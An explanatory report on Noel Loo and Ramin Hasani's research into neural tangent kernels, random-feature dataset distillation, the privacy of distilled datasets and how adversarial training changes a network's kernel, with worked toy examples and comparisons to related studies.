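# Noel Loo and Ramin Hasani's research on neural tangent kernels and dataset distillation

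## What are neural tangent kernels and dataset distillation, and who did this research?

A neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are by how much a training step on one would change a neural network's output on the other. Dataset distillation creates a small synthetic dataset that trains a model to nearly the accuracy it would reach on the full dataset. Between 2022 and 2024, Noel Loo and Ramin Hasani of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published three papers that draw on these ideas.

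Loo, Hasani, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus wrote two papers that appeared at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and posted both on 21 October 2022. *Efficient Dataset Distillation using Random Feature Approximation* gives a faster distillation method. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* tracks a network's kernel during training on either ordinary images or images altered to cause errors. Mathias Lechner joined the same four for *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024 and examines how training images can be recovered from a network's weights.

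After engineering degrees at Cambridge, Loo began a doctorate in computer science at MIT in September 2021, supervised by Rus and Hasani. Hasani co-founded Liquid AI, a company that builds AI models, and is now its chief executive. Loo's other co-authors on these three papers, Lechner, Amini and Rus, are also co-founders, according to Liquid AI's *Team* page. ML Anthology's *Loo, Noel* lists two more distillation papers with Hasani, from 2023 and 2024.

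### Kernels and kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring their similarity. Every kernel has a feature map φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and the kernel is the dot product of two such lists: k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′). Its value is large when the two inputs' features point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

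Kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. One linear system gives the weights. For many new inputs at once, Loo and colleagues write the whole procedure in a line:

prediction = K_TS (K_SS + λI)⁻¹ y_S

S is the support set, the examples from which the method learns, and y_S holds their labels. T is the target set, the inputs to predict. K_SS is the square table of similarities between all pairs of support examples, and K_TS has one row for each target input and one column for each support example. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a small number called the ridge. The product (K_SS + λI)⁻¹ y_S gives the weights, and multiplying K_TS by this product gives the weighted sums. For images in ten classes, each label is a row of ten numbers with a one in the position of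 the correct class, and the formula returns ten outputs per image.

If λ = 0 and K_SS is invertible, the predictions on the support set match its labels exactly. A positive λ makes this fit slightly worse but keeps the weights smaller. Without it, two nearly identical examples with different labels could produce huge weights of opposite sign.

A kernel method uses a kernel chosen beforehand, so it can compute predictions with linear algebra instead of a gradual search. A neural network is usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and its output depends on those parameters in a complicated, nonlinear way. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that for very wide networks, this training becomes equivalent to a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

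### The neural tangent kernel

Write f(x) for the network's output and ∇f(x) for its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each parameter changes. A small gradient step on a training example x′ moves the parameters along ∇f(x′), by an amount that depends on the learning rate and on the error at x′. The output on some other input x then shifts by that amount times a dot product, and this dot product is the neural tangent kernel:

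k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The feature map is therefore the gradient. In a finite network, the gradient depends on the current parameters, so the kernel starts out random and changes during training. The kernel of an actual network at a given moment is called the empirical NTK. Jacot and colleagues showed that as the hidden layers grow wider without limit, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its random starting weights. In that limit, the kernel also stays the same throughout training.

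The kernel stays the same because thousands of units in a wide layer contribute to each output, so each has to change only slightly for the network to fit the labels. If no unit changes much, neither do the gradients. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, using networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the kernel was roughly inversely proportional to the width.

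Squared error turns a fixed kernel into a regression. Under that loss the outputs on the training set obey

df/dt = −η K_SS (f − y_S)

where η is the learning rate. If K_SS is constant, this is a linear differential equation, and the errors decay as e^(−ηK_SS t). Lee and colleagues solved it for an arbitrary input x. When training has run its course, the prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K_xS K_SS⁻¹ (y_S − f₀(S))

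with f₀ for the output of the untrained network and K_xS for the similarities between x and the support examples. Without f₀ this is kernel ridge regression at λ = 0. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) gives two ways to get rid of f₀ while keeping the kernel. One can subtract the starting output throughout training, or one can train the scaled difference of two identical copies of the network, which starts at zero. The ridge has a counterpart in the network as well: a positive λ corresponds to a penalty on weights for leaving their initial values.

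The equivalence theorem that Arora and colleagues proved in 2019 covers an idealised case. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions it requires beyond those of the NTK itself: ReLU-type activations, which set negative numbers to zero; hidden layers of equal and sufficiently large width; test inputs of length one; and no ridge.

### How a finite network departs from a fixed kernel

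A network with four parameters is enough to show a kernel changing. Let

f(x) = w₁a₁x₁ + w₂a₂x₂

so that each of the two input coordinates passes through two weights in turn. The gradient with respect to (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) is (a₁x₁, w₁x₁, a₂x₂, w₂x₂), and the kernel is

k(x, x′) = (w₁² + a₁²) x₁x₁′ + (w₂² + a₂²) x₂x₂′

When all four weights are 1, the kernel is 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′. We then train the network on the point (1, 0) with label 4 and the point (0, 1) with label 1. The output on (0, 1) is already right. Fitting (1, 0) requires w₁a₁ = 4, and gradient descent raises w₁ and a₁ together until both equal 2. The kernel is now 8x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, so the first coordinate counts four times as much as the second in measuring how similar two inputs are. Researchers call this kind of change feature learning, and it cannot happen when the kernel is fixed in advance.

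To put a number on such changes, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of two kernel matrices:

d(K, K′) = 1 − Tr(KᵀK′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The trace term multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. On the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the toy kernel has 2 and 2 on its diagonal before training, 8 and 2 afterwards, and zeros elsewhere. The products sum to 2×8 + 2×2 = 20. The norms are √8 and √68, which multiply to about 23.3, so the distance is 1 − 20/23.3, or about 0.14. Loo and Hasani adopted the measure in their second and third papers. Loo and colleagues say the distance is zero only when the two matrices are equal. This is slightly too strong, because doubling every entry of one of two equal matrices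 also leaves the distance at zero.

In practical networks, the kernel changes most early in training. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet20, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. Loo and colleagues studied ResNet-18, a much larger network of the same family. They computed its kernel on 500 training images and found it close to its final form within about 30 of 100 epochs. They take this to mean that the features are then fixed and the rest of training fits a linear classifier on top of them. That is a fair approximation, though the kernels in Fort and colleagues' study kept improving well after the first few epochs.

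One can find out how much the early change matters by stopping it. Linearized training picks a set of parameters θ_t, replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around them, and trains the expansion:

f_lin(x) = f_t(x) + (θ − θ_t) · ∇f_t(x)

Since ∇f_t(x) no longer depends on θ, the kernel stays fixed. In the toy model, linearized at the start, the output on (1, 0) is 1 plus the changes in w₁ and a₁. Training raises both weights by 1.5, to 2.5, so the linearized output matches the label, 4. The original network would output 6.25 with these weights. Centered training also drops the term f_t(x), so the new model keeps the kernel but not the earlier predictions.

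Fort and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way for some number of epochs, then switched to linearized training. After only three or four epochs of ordinary training, the frozen kernel made at most a third as many errors as the kernel at initialization. The kernel matched a full run of 200 epochs after 30 to 90 epochs of ordinary training. The theory assumes tiny steps, but large learning rates cannot fully explain why ordinary training did better. It beat linearized training even at very low learning rates when the switch came in the first few epochs.

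### Dataset distillation and Kernel Inducing Points

In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) compressed MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into ten synthetic images, one per digit. After a few gradient steps on those ten, a network with fixed starting weights performed nearly as well as one trained on the full set. The synthetic images don't have to resemble real digits, because they only serve as training data.

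Finding them means solving one optimisation inside another, which Google Research's *Training Machine Learning Models More Efficiently with Dataset Distillation* (2021) describes as an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop trains a model on the synthetic set S and arrives at parameters θ(S). The outer loop adjusts S so that the model with parameters θ(S) makes the smallest possible error on the real set T:

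choose S to minimise L_T(θ(S)), where θ(S) minimises L_S(θ)

The outer loop is difficult because working out how a change in one pixel of S would affect the final error requires differentiating through the whole inner training run. In *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022) call the computation and memory this takes a key challenge of the field.

With kernel ridge regression as the model, the inner loop disappears, because the formula gives the trained model's predictions outright. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020) built a distillation method on this, Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), and Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, extended it to the kernels of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Its loss is

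L(S) = ½ ‖y_T − K_TS (K_SS + λI)⁻¹ y_S‖²

The second term is the regression's prediction for the real images, with the NTK as the kernel. It is used in place of the output of an infinitely wide network trained on S. KIP draws a batch of real images, computes the loss, updates the pixels of S (and, in some versions, the labels) by gradient descent, and repeats with a fresh batch.

The toy kernel shows that a distilled set can work perfectly with the kernel used to produce it and fail with another. Suppose that the real dataset holds any number of points, each with the label 4x₁ + x₂. Under the starting kernel 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, with no ridge, a single synthetic point at (4, 1) with the label 17 is a perfect distilled set. The regression predicts 17 × (8x₁ + 2x₂) / 34, which equals 4x₁ + x₂ for every x. With the later kernel, 8x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, the same point gives a prediction of 4.18 at (1, 0),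 close to the correct value of 4, but 0.26 at (0, 1), where the correct value is 1.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same problem. With ten distilled images, one per class, kernel regression classified about 65% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. They also trained ordinary finite networks on distilled images, and the best of these reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10 with one image per class. Kernel regression on that same distilled set, which was different from the one used for the 65% figure, scored 9.2 percentage points higher, or about 59%. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding gap was 18.1 points. Computing the exact kernels also took hundreds of processors for each distillation run.

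### The question the three papers share

All three of Loo and Hasani's papers depend on how closely a real network behaves like a fixed kernel. Their distillation method, Random Feature Approximation Distillation (RFAD), replaces KIP's exact kernel with an estimate from random networks that takes much less computation. The images it produces are useful to a finite network only to the extent that the network behaves like kernel regression. The second paper measures how adversarial training, which uses images altered to maximize the network's error, changes the kernel and what a classifier gains from the changed kernel. In the third, Loo and colleagues find that the less the kernel changes during training, the more accurately an attacker who knows the initial and final weights can recover the training images.

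## How does the random-feature method distill a dataset, and does the result protect privacy?

RFAD follows the same loop as KIP, but Loo and colleagues replaced the kernel, the way of computing it and the loss.

### A kernel estimated from random networks

Even before training, a neural network gives some measure of similarity, because two images that are alike tend to produce similar outputs whatever the random weights. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel is the average product of the two outputs over all random draws of the weights, in the limit of infinite width:

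k(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)]

The NTK adds up contributions from the weights of every layer, and the NNGP kernel is the last layer's contribution. For example, suppose the toy network f(x) = w₁a₁x₁ + w₂a₂x₂ has independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1. Its NNGP kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. Its NTK averages 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′, where half comes from the last-layer weights, w₁ and w₂, and half from a₁ and a₂. The two kernels differ only by a factor of two, so without a ridge they give the same predictions.

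In deeper networks the kernels also differ in shape. Loo and colleagues argue that the last layer still dominates, because the earlier layers' terms are multiplied by factors of at most 1. They checked this by distilling images with the estimated NNGP kernel and then running the regression with the exact NTK. On most datasets accuracy fell by no more than a few percentage points. The largest drop was 8 points, on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

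The advantage of the NNGP kernel is that one can estimate it by running images through random networks, with no gradients with respect to the weights. One iteration of RFAD goes as follows:

1. Draw 5,120 real images and eight networks with new random weights. Each network has three convolutional layers with 256 channels.
2. Pass the real and synthetic images through all eight networks. Each network returns 4,096 numbers per image, so every image gets a list of 32,768 features.
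3. Estimate the kernel value of each pair of images as the dot product of their lists, divided by 32,768.
4. Solve the regression on the synthetic images and predict the labels of the real ones.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the synthetic pixels by gradient descent.

With 5,120 real and 100 synthetic images, the exact method needs 512,000 kernel values, one for each pair of real and synthetic images, and calculates each separately through all the layers. RFAD passes the 5,220 images through eight networks, for 41,760 passes in total, then computes all the kernel values with a fast matrix multiplication. Doubling the number of synthetic images would double the exact method's count to 1,024,000 but raise RFAD's only to 42,560.

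An iteration takes an estimated 2.4 seconds with RFAD and 460 seconds with KIP, about 190 times as long. Loo and colleagues calculated KIP's time from a formula its developers had published, and they added 40% to their own RFAD measurements to allow for a different graphics card. The gap is so wide that a moderate error in either estimate would matter little. Every RFAD run finished in under ten hours on one graphics card, whereas KIP needs several hundred GPU hours.

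Using the random estimate reduces accuracy only slightly if there are enough features. When Loo and colleagues varied the number and width of the networks at test time, accuracy depended almost entirely on the total number of features. Even networks with a single channel per layer reached 70% on CIFAR-10 when enough of them were used.

### A loss suited to classification

KIP minimises squared error, which can penalise a correct answer more than a wrong one. In Loo and colleagues' example, two images have the label 1, and the other class has the label −1. The regression outputs 5 for the first image and −1 for the second. The first output has the correct sign, but its squared error is (5 − 1)² = 16, while the wrong output's is only (−1 − 1)² = 4. A handful of synthetic images can't fit everything, so distillation uses much of their limited capacity to fit images that the regression already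 classifies correctly.

RFAD divides the outputs by a temperature τ, turns them into class probabilities and applies cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With τ = 1, the two-class version of this loss is about 0.007 for the output of 5 and 1.31 for the output of −1. RFAD learns τ together with the images. Changing only the loss raised accuracy by up to 8 points, with the largest gain on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) using one image per class.

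### What the distilled images can train

With fixed synthetic labels, kernel regression on RFAD's images reached 73.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, compared with 67.0% for KIP. When both methods could also adjust the labels, KIP led by 75.6% to 73.7%. Loo and colleagues suspect that the random kernel estimates make RFAD's gradients noisier. KIP also benefited from data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images), which RFAD did not use.

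Finite networks trained on the RFAD images reached 66.3% accuracy, against 62.7% for KIP's. Loo and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to two changes in training: subtracting each network's initial output throughout, and scaling up the labels. With fixed labels, the networks reached 66.1% with both changes, 63.4% without the label scaling, and 56.9% without the subtraction, which is below KIP's result. The comparison therefore does not show that RFAD's images are better training data for finite networks.

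The images also work better in networks of the same type as the one used to make them. Many image networks include instance normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel of each image to a standard mean and spread. RFAD images made without this layer gave 66.1% accuracy in finite networks that also lacked it, but only 45.1% in networks that had it. Images made with the layer gave 63.5% in networks that had it and 36.3% in networks that did not. Loo and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method. Anyone who publishes an RFAD set would need to know what type of network its users will train.

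Finding out which images a prediction depends on also takes little computation when the distilled set is small. Loo and colleagues define a distilled image's influence score as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities after removing that image and solving the regression again.

### Distilled sets made mostly of noise

Loo and colleagues proposed giving users a distilled set in place of sensitive data. Ordinary RFAD is an awkward choice for this because its synthetic images start as real training images. They therefore designed a variant that starts from white noise and never changes a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the pixel values.

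Accuracy fell slowly as ρ rose. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class and 90% of the values left as noise, the regression reached 40.6%, compared with 16.1% for a baseline of natural images. The other test was to label faces as male or female in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With two images, one per class, and 95% noise, the accuracy is 81% in the paper's text but 86.9% in a figure caption. A model trained on the full dataset reached 97.6%. Each noise level had only one run.

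The argument for privacy is that many different datasets could produce the same distilled set, so nobody can reverse the process. It also relies on the fact that real photographs almost never look like white noise, so a set made mostly of noise must differ greatly from every real image. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that this protection falls short of differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what an algorithm releases. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set of possible outputs O,

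P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

When ε is small and δ is near zero, the output looks almost the same whether or not a particular example was in the training data. This limits membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether the example was included. An attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) gives its upper limit as (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + δ. If δ is negligible, the limit is about 5% for ε = 0.1 and 76% for ε = 2.

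Distance from real images gives no such limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so ten synthetic images at 90% noise still have about 3,070 adjustable numbers in total, as many as one complete photograph. Distillation doesn't try to store a photograph in those numbers, but they could depend heavily on one person's picture even if the synthetic images are far from every real one. An attacker can also compare distances. The test in *Democratising Clinical AI* relies on the hypothesis that records used in distillation are closer to the synthetic data than unseen records are, which could be true even if every real record is far away. Loo and colleagues measured the accuracy of their noisy sets but did not attack them.

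### The dispute over "privacy for free"

Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, made the much stronger claim that distillation, which they call dataset condensation, protects privacy as a by-product. They imagined a company that condenses its customers' images and sends only the synthetic ones to a cloud server. The server's operator sees the synthetic set and the model trained on it, and tries to work out who was in the original data. For a simplified case, they derived that one of n real examples changes the distribution of models trained on m synthetic images by an amount of order m/n. They also attacked models trained on sets from several methods, including KIP, and reported that condensation cut the attacker's advantage to zero. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICML.

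Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found an error in Dong and colleagues' main comparison. Dong and colleagues used a trivial baseline that keeps a random 1% of the real images and discards the rest. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for this baseline and 1.06% ± 1.20% for distribution matching, the condensation method they focused on. But they tested distribution matching on all of CIFAR-10, and the baseline only on the images it had kept plus an equal number of others. Half of the baseline's test images were therefore ones the model had trained on directly, which an attacker can easily identify. On the whole dataset, the baseline's attack advantage was 1.6%. By this measure, distribution matching protects privacy no better than the baseline, within the margin of error.

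The reply also compared distribution matching with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to guarantee differential privacy. Models trained on the condensed sets were 59% accurate. Earlier work with DP-SGD had reached 64% and 66% at ε = 2, with an attack advantage below 0.8%. Carlini and colleagues used DP-SGD at ε = 8 to train the architecture that Dong and colleagues had used, and got 61% accuracy and an advantage of 2.8%. That advantage is nominally higher than the one for distribution matching, but they consider the difference within the margin of error.

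An average over a dataset can hide a severe leak for a few people, so Carlini and colleagues constructed a bad case. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, keeping only one image of a particular class in the first and two in the second. After condensing both versions and training models on the results, they could always tell which version a model came from. A differentially private method with a small ε would have made the two nearly impossible to tell apart.

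The theory also had problems. In the simplified case, condensation only shifts the starting images so that their average matches the average of the real data. If the starting images are a random sample of real ones, the averages nearly match already, so the "synthetic" images are almost exact copies of them. The proof also assumed a distribution of trained models that by itself implies differential privacy.

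Carlini and colleagues make the stronger case. Their corrected baseline removes the evidence that condensation helps protect privacy, and the experiment with one class shows that distribution matching can reveal a single image. They did not test an attack on KIP, and neither paper covers RFAD, which appeared after both, in October 2022.

### Tests of leakage since 2025

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested four distillation methods, none of them kernel-based. They distilled CIFAR-10 into sets of 1,000 synthetic images per class and trained networks on them. To approximate the people whose data is most at risk, they mislabelled 500 real images, because a network can learn wrong labels only by memorising them. They measured how many of these images an attacker could identify as training data while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of images that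 were not in the training data.

| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 100.00% |
| Distribution matching | private training images | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | private training images | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | images from another dataset | 80.42% | 0.18% |
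| DP-SGD, stronger privacy | none | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, higher accuracy | none | 90.36% | 9.31% |

The leak came almost entirely from the starting images. With distribution matching, the attacker identified 88.89% of the mislabelled images used as starting points and 0.16% of the others. About a fifth of the training images were starting points, which explains the overall rate of 18%.

Trajectory matching makes a network's weights follow the same path on synthetic data as on real data. It seems much safer in the table, but the attack examined only the trained model, not the synthetic images. When the method started from private images, Zhao and Zhang could see those images in the finished synthetic set. DP-SGD gave the best overall trade-off between privacy, accuracy and training time.

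These results suggest that ordinary RFAD could expose the real images it starts from, although none of these studies tested this. The noise variant avoids that source of leakage. This protection reduces accuracy in distribution matching too, which lost about 12 points when it started from noise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attacked published sets from five trajectory-matching methods. When a network trains on a distilled set, the way its loss falls depends on the method and architecture that produced the set. The attacker learns to identify both from this pattern, trains a copy of the owner's model on the published set, and uses the copy to infer which images were in the original training data and to generate likely training images. Chen and colleagues report success at every stage, but their standard for recovering an image is lenient. They count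 a generated image as recovered if the owner's model puts it in the intended class, so a realistic picture of a cat would pass even if it resembled no cat in the training data. The evidence on membership therefore bears more directly on privacy than the evidence on recovery.

A kernel method can have a formal privacy guarantee if its designers build one in. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) lists a differentially private version of KIP, which Vinaroz and Park published in 2023.

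### Later papers, the field and the patent

Loo and Hasani's group went on to develop a distillation method in *Dataset Distillation with Convexified Implicit Gradients* (2023) that estimates how the synthetic images affect the final model without differentiating through the whole training run. In *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023), Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues, including Loo and Hasani, proved that small distilled sets exist for kernel ridge regression with kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. The sufficient size grows slightly faster than the kernel's effective number of degrees of freedom, and the predictions differ from those of the full dataset by a mean squared error of at most 8λ, where λ is the ridge. This approximation guarantee holds under certain assumptions and is compatible with the finding in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset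 Distillation* that exact distillation is impossible for kernel regression in general.

*Large Scale Dataset Distillation with Domain Shift* (2024) treats the difference between synthetic and real images as a domain shift, meaning a change in the kind of data a model receives. The group's reconstruction paper from the same year links distillation to privacy by proving that recovering training images from a network's weights is a form of distillation.

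Bo, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Distillation via Spectral Filtering*, list kernel methods as one of four main families of dataset distillation and cite Loo's work as an example. They describe kernel methods and trajectory matching as usually more accurate than the simpler families but say they require more computation. The benchmark *DD-Ranking* (2025) covers 13 methods, none of them kernel-based. In most of its comparisons using soft labels, which give a probability for each class, randomly chosen real images outperformed distilled ones, which casts doubt on reported progress across the field.

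RFAD distills data with a kernel that takes little compute. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) do the reverse, using distilled data to reduce the compute needed to calculate a trained network's NTK. Distillation cut the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 20 to 100.

RFAD is patented. According to Justia's *Patents by Inventor Noel Loo*, Loo, Hasani, Amini and Rus applied for US patent 12646295 in May 2023 and received it on 2 June 2026. The abstract names RFAD and describes its NNGP approximation, its modified loss and a speedup of at least 100 times over KIP. It also lists data privacy preservation among the method's uses.

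## What does adversarial training do to a network's kernel, and does freezing the kernel help?

RFAD uses kernels from untrained random networks. In their second paper, Loo and colleagues studied how training changes a kernel and whether the changed kernel alone can make a classifier hard to fool.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. With images, researchers usually limit how far each colour value may move. These values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 4/255 allows a change of at most four steps, which is barely visible. Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence against such changes. Networks that Loo and colleagues trained normally on clean images had robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial examples) close to zero.

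Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

where x is a training image, y its label and L the loss. The inner maximum picks the most damaging version of each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to classify that version correctly. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss depends on each colour value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats. Running the same attack on test images gives the robust accuracy.

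### A design that separates the kernel from the classifier

Loo and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for t epochs, with t between 0 and 100, using either clean or adversarial images. They then froze the kernel and trained for another 100 epochs on clean images, with linearized or centered training. They also froze the running averages in the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, because changing these averages would change the kernel.

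Centering matters because linearized training keeps the first stage's output. If the first stage has already fitted the training data, the second stage has little to add, and in these experiments its contribution was very small once the first stage had lasted 30 epochs. The linearized model therefore mostly repeats the first stage's predictions, including its mistakes on attacked images. Centering removes that output, so the model returns zero for every image at the start of the second stage and has to learn the task again from the frozen features. If it then resists attack after training only on clean images in that stage, the resistance must come from the kernel, provided that the attack works properly on centered models.

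### How the kernel changes

Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final kernels differed. In another run, Loo and colleagues switched from clean to adversarial images after 50 epochs, and the kernel changed again, though far less than it had at the start. They conclude that the ordinary kernel is more similar to the adversarial kernel than to the random kernel it started from.

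The adversarial kernel also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its weight over its eigenvectors. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues and pᵢ is each one's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and N if all N eigenvalues are equal. The toy kernel from the introduction had eigenvalues 2 and 2 before training, so its effective rank was 2. After training, its eigenvalues were 8 and 2, which lowered its effective rank to about 1.65.

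To see what the kernels respond to, the team generated images whose features lined up with each kernel's top four eigenvectors. The initial kernel's images looked like pure noise. The ordinary kernel's images showed some outlines of objects but little that a person could interpret, while the adversarial kernel's images clearly belonged to different classes. Each class output of a network also has its own kernel, and adversarial training made these kernels match their own classes less closely. Loo and colleagues suggest that the classes share more features, but say this needs further study.

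Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network, with adversarial perturbations limited to 8/255. The kernel moved further under adversarial training than under ordinary training, and settled much earlier. Under ordinary training, it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. They find this unsurprising, since a robust model should be more cautious about judging two images similar.

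Tsilivis and Kempe's results fit less well with those on effective rank. The 20 largest eigenvalues held a greater share of the weight in their adversarial kernel than in their ordinary one, which would normally mean a lower effective rank. The two measures can disagree because Tsilivis and Kempe squared the eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones more influence. The networks also differed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) dispute the findings more directly in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*. They trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel hardly changed between epochs 10 and 100, then changed sharply after the first cut. Before that cut, robust models had the higher effective rank, as in the earlier study. Afterward, effective rank was similar for ordinary training and two forms of adversarial training,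 and lower for a third form that resists overfitting. Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not reflect robustness, and their longer runs make this convincing.

They also found that different training methods led to the same kernel in the early phase, and to very different ones only after the learning rate fell. The size of the attack can't explain this disagreement, because Li and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, where Loo and colleagues found a slightly larger gap between the two kernels than at 4/255. However, both groups found that early ordinary training takes the kernel most of the way to the adversarial one. Li and colleagues therefore trained on clean images for 100 epochs and on adversarial images for the next 100, which cut the training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds with similar accuracy.

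### Robust accuracy with a frozen kernel

The table gives Loo and colleagues' main results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 4/255, averaged over three runs. Every row except the top one uses centered training in the second stage.

| Frozen kernel | Second-stage images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full adversarial training) | none | 81.58% | 51.77% ± 0.80 |
| Initial | clean | 34.11% | 0.00% |
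| Initial | adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% ± 4.45 |
| Ordinary, epoch 100 | clean | 85.06% | 41.41% ± 9.75 |
| Ordinary, epoch 100 | adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% ± 1.91 |
| Adversarial, epoch 10 | clean | 81.73% | 62.09% ± 1.76 |
| Adversarial, epoch 100 | clean | 79.65% | 55.46% ± 1.79 |
| Adversarial, epoch 100 | adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% ± 1.56 |

With the adversarial kernel, a classifier trained only on clean images in the second stage beat full adversarial training by 3.7 points. It did even better with the kernel from epoch 10, although the network's own robust accuracy at that epoch was only 48.73%. This could reduce the computation needed to train robust models, because linearized training takes about twice as much as ordinary training, and adversarial training takes considerably more. On CIFAR-100, the final adversarial kernel gave a similar gain, from 24.42% to 27.35%.

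The ordinary kernel gave 41.41% even though neither stage used adversarial images, but this result varied a great deal between runs, so the figure is rough. The fully trained network has almost no robustness, although its final kernel has some. Loo and colleagues suggest this is because the network's output builds up over the whole of training, and most of it comes from the early kernels, which are not robust. By the time the kernel has improved, the network has already fitted the data and has little left to learn.

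Adversarial training over the frozen ordinary kernel gave the highest robust accuracy, 76.15%. The team has no firm explanation. One suggestion is that the first stage learns the broad structure of the task, leaving the second to handle small changes around each image. Another is that adversarial training is more stable when only the weights of a linear model can change.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, centered training on clean images with the adversarial kernel scored 49.15%, again better than the 35.80% from full adversarial training. The ordinary kernel gave 32.29%, with a spread of 8.36 points.

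Loo and colleagues then tested whether the kernel had to stay frozen. They started from the adversarial kernel at epoch 10 and subtracted the earlier output as before, but trained the actual network instead of its linear approximation. Robust accuracy fell from 62.09% to 44.99% with a low learning rate and 44.39% with a higher one, while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. When they kept centered training but let the batch normalisation averages change, clean accuracy dropped to 30.80% and robust accuracy to 19.45%. They concluded that the full benefit depends on frozen features.

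### What other work predicts for fixed kernels

Freezing the kernel does not by itself make a model robust. For a linear model with weights w, moving the input by a distance α can change the prediction by as much as α‖w‖, so large weights make the model fragile. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that exactly fitting noisy labels can make these weights very large. Under their conditions, as the dataset grows, the error on clean inputs goes to zero while the error under attack grows without limit. They proved a parallel result for two-layer networks with a fixed NTK. In the linear case, under suitable conditions, adding a ridge penalty cannot make both errors small. The noise is essential, because a linear model that fits noiseless data stays robust.

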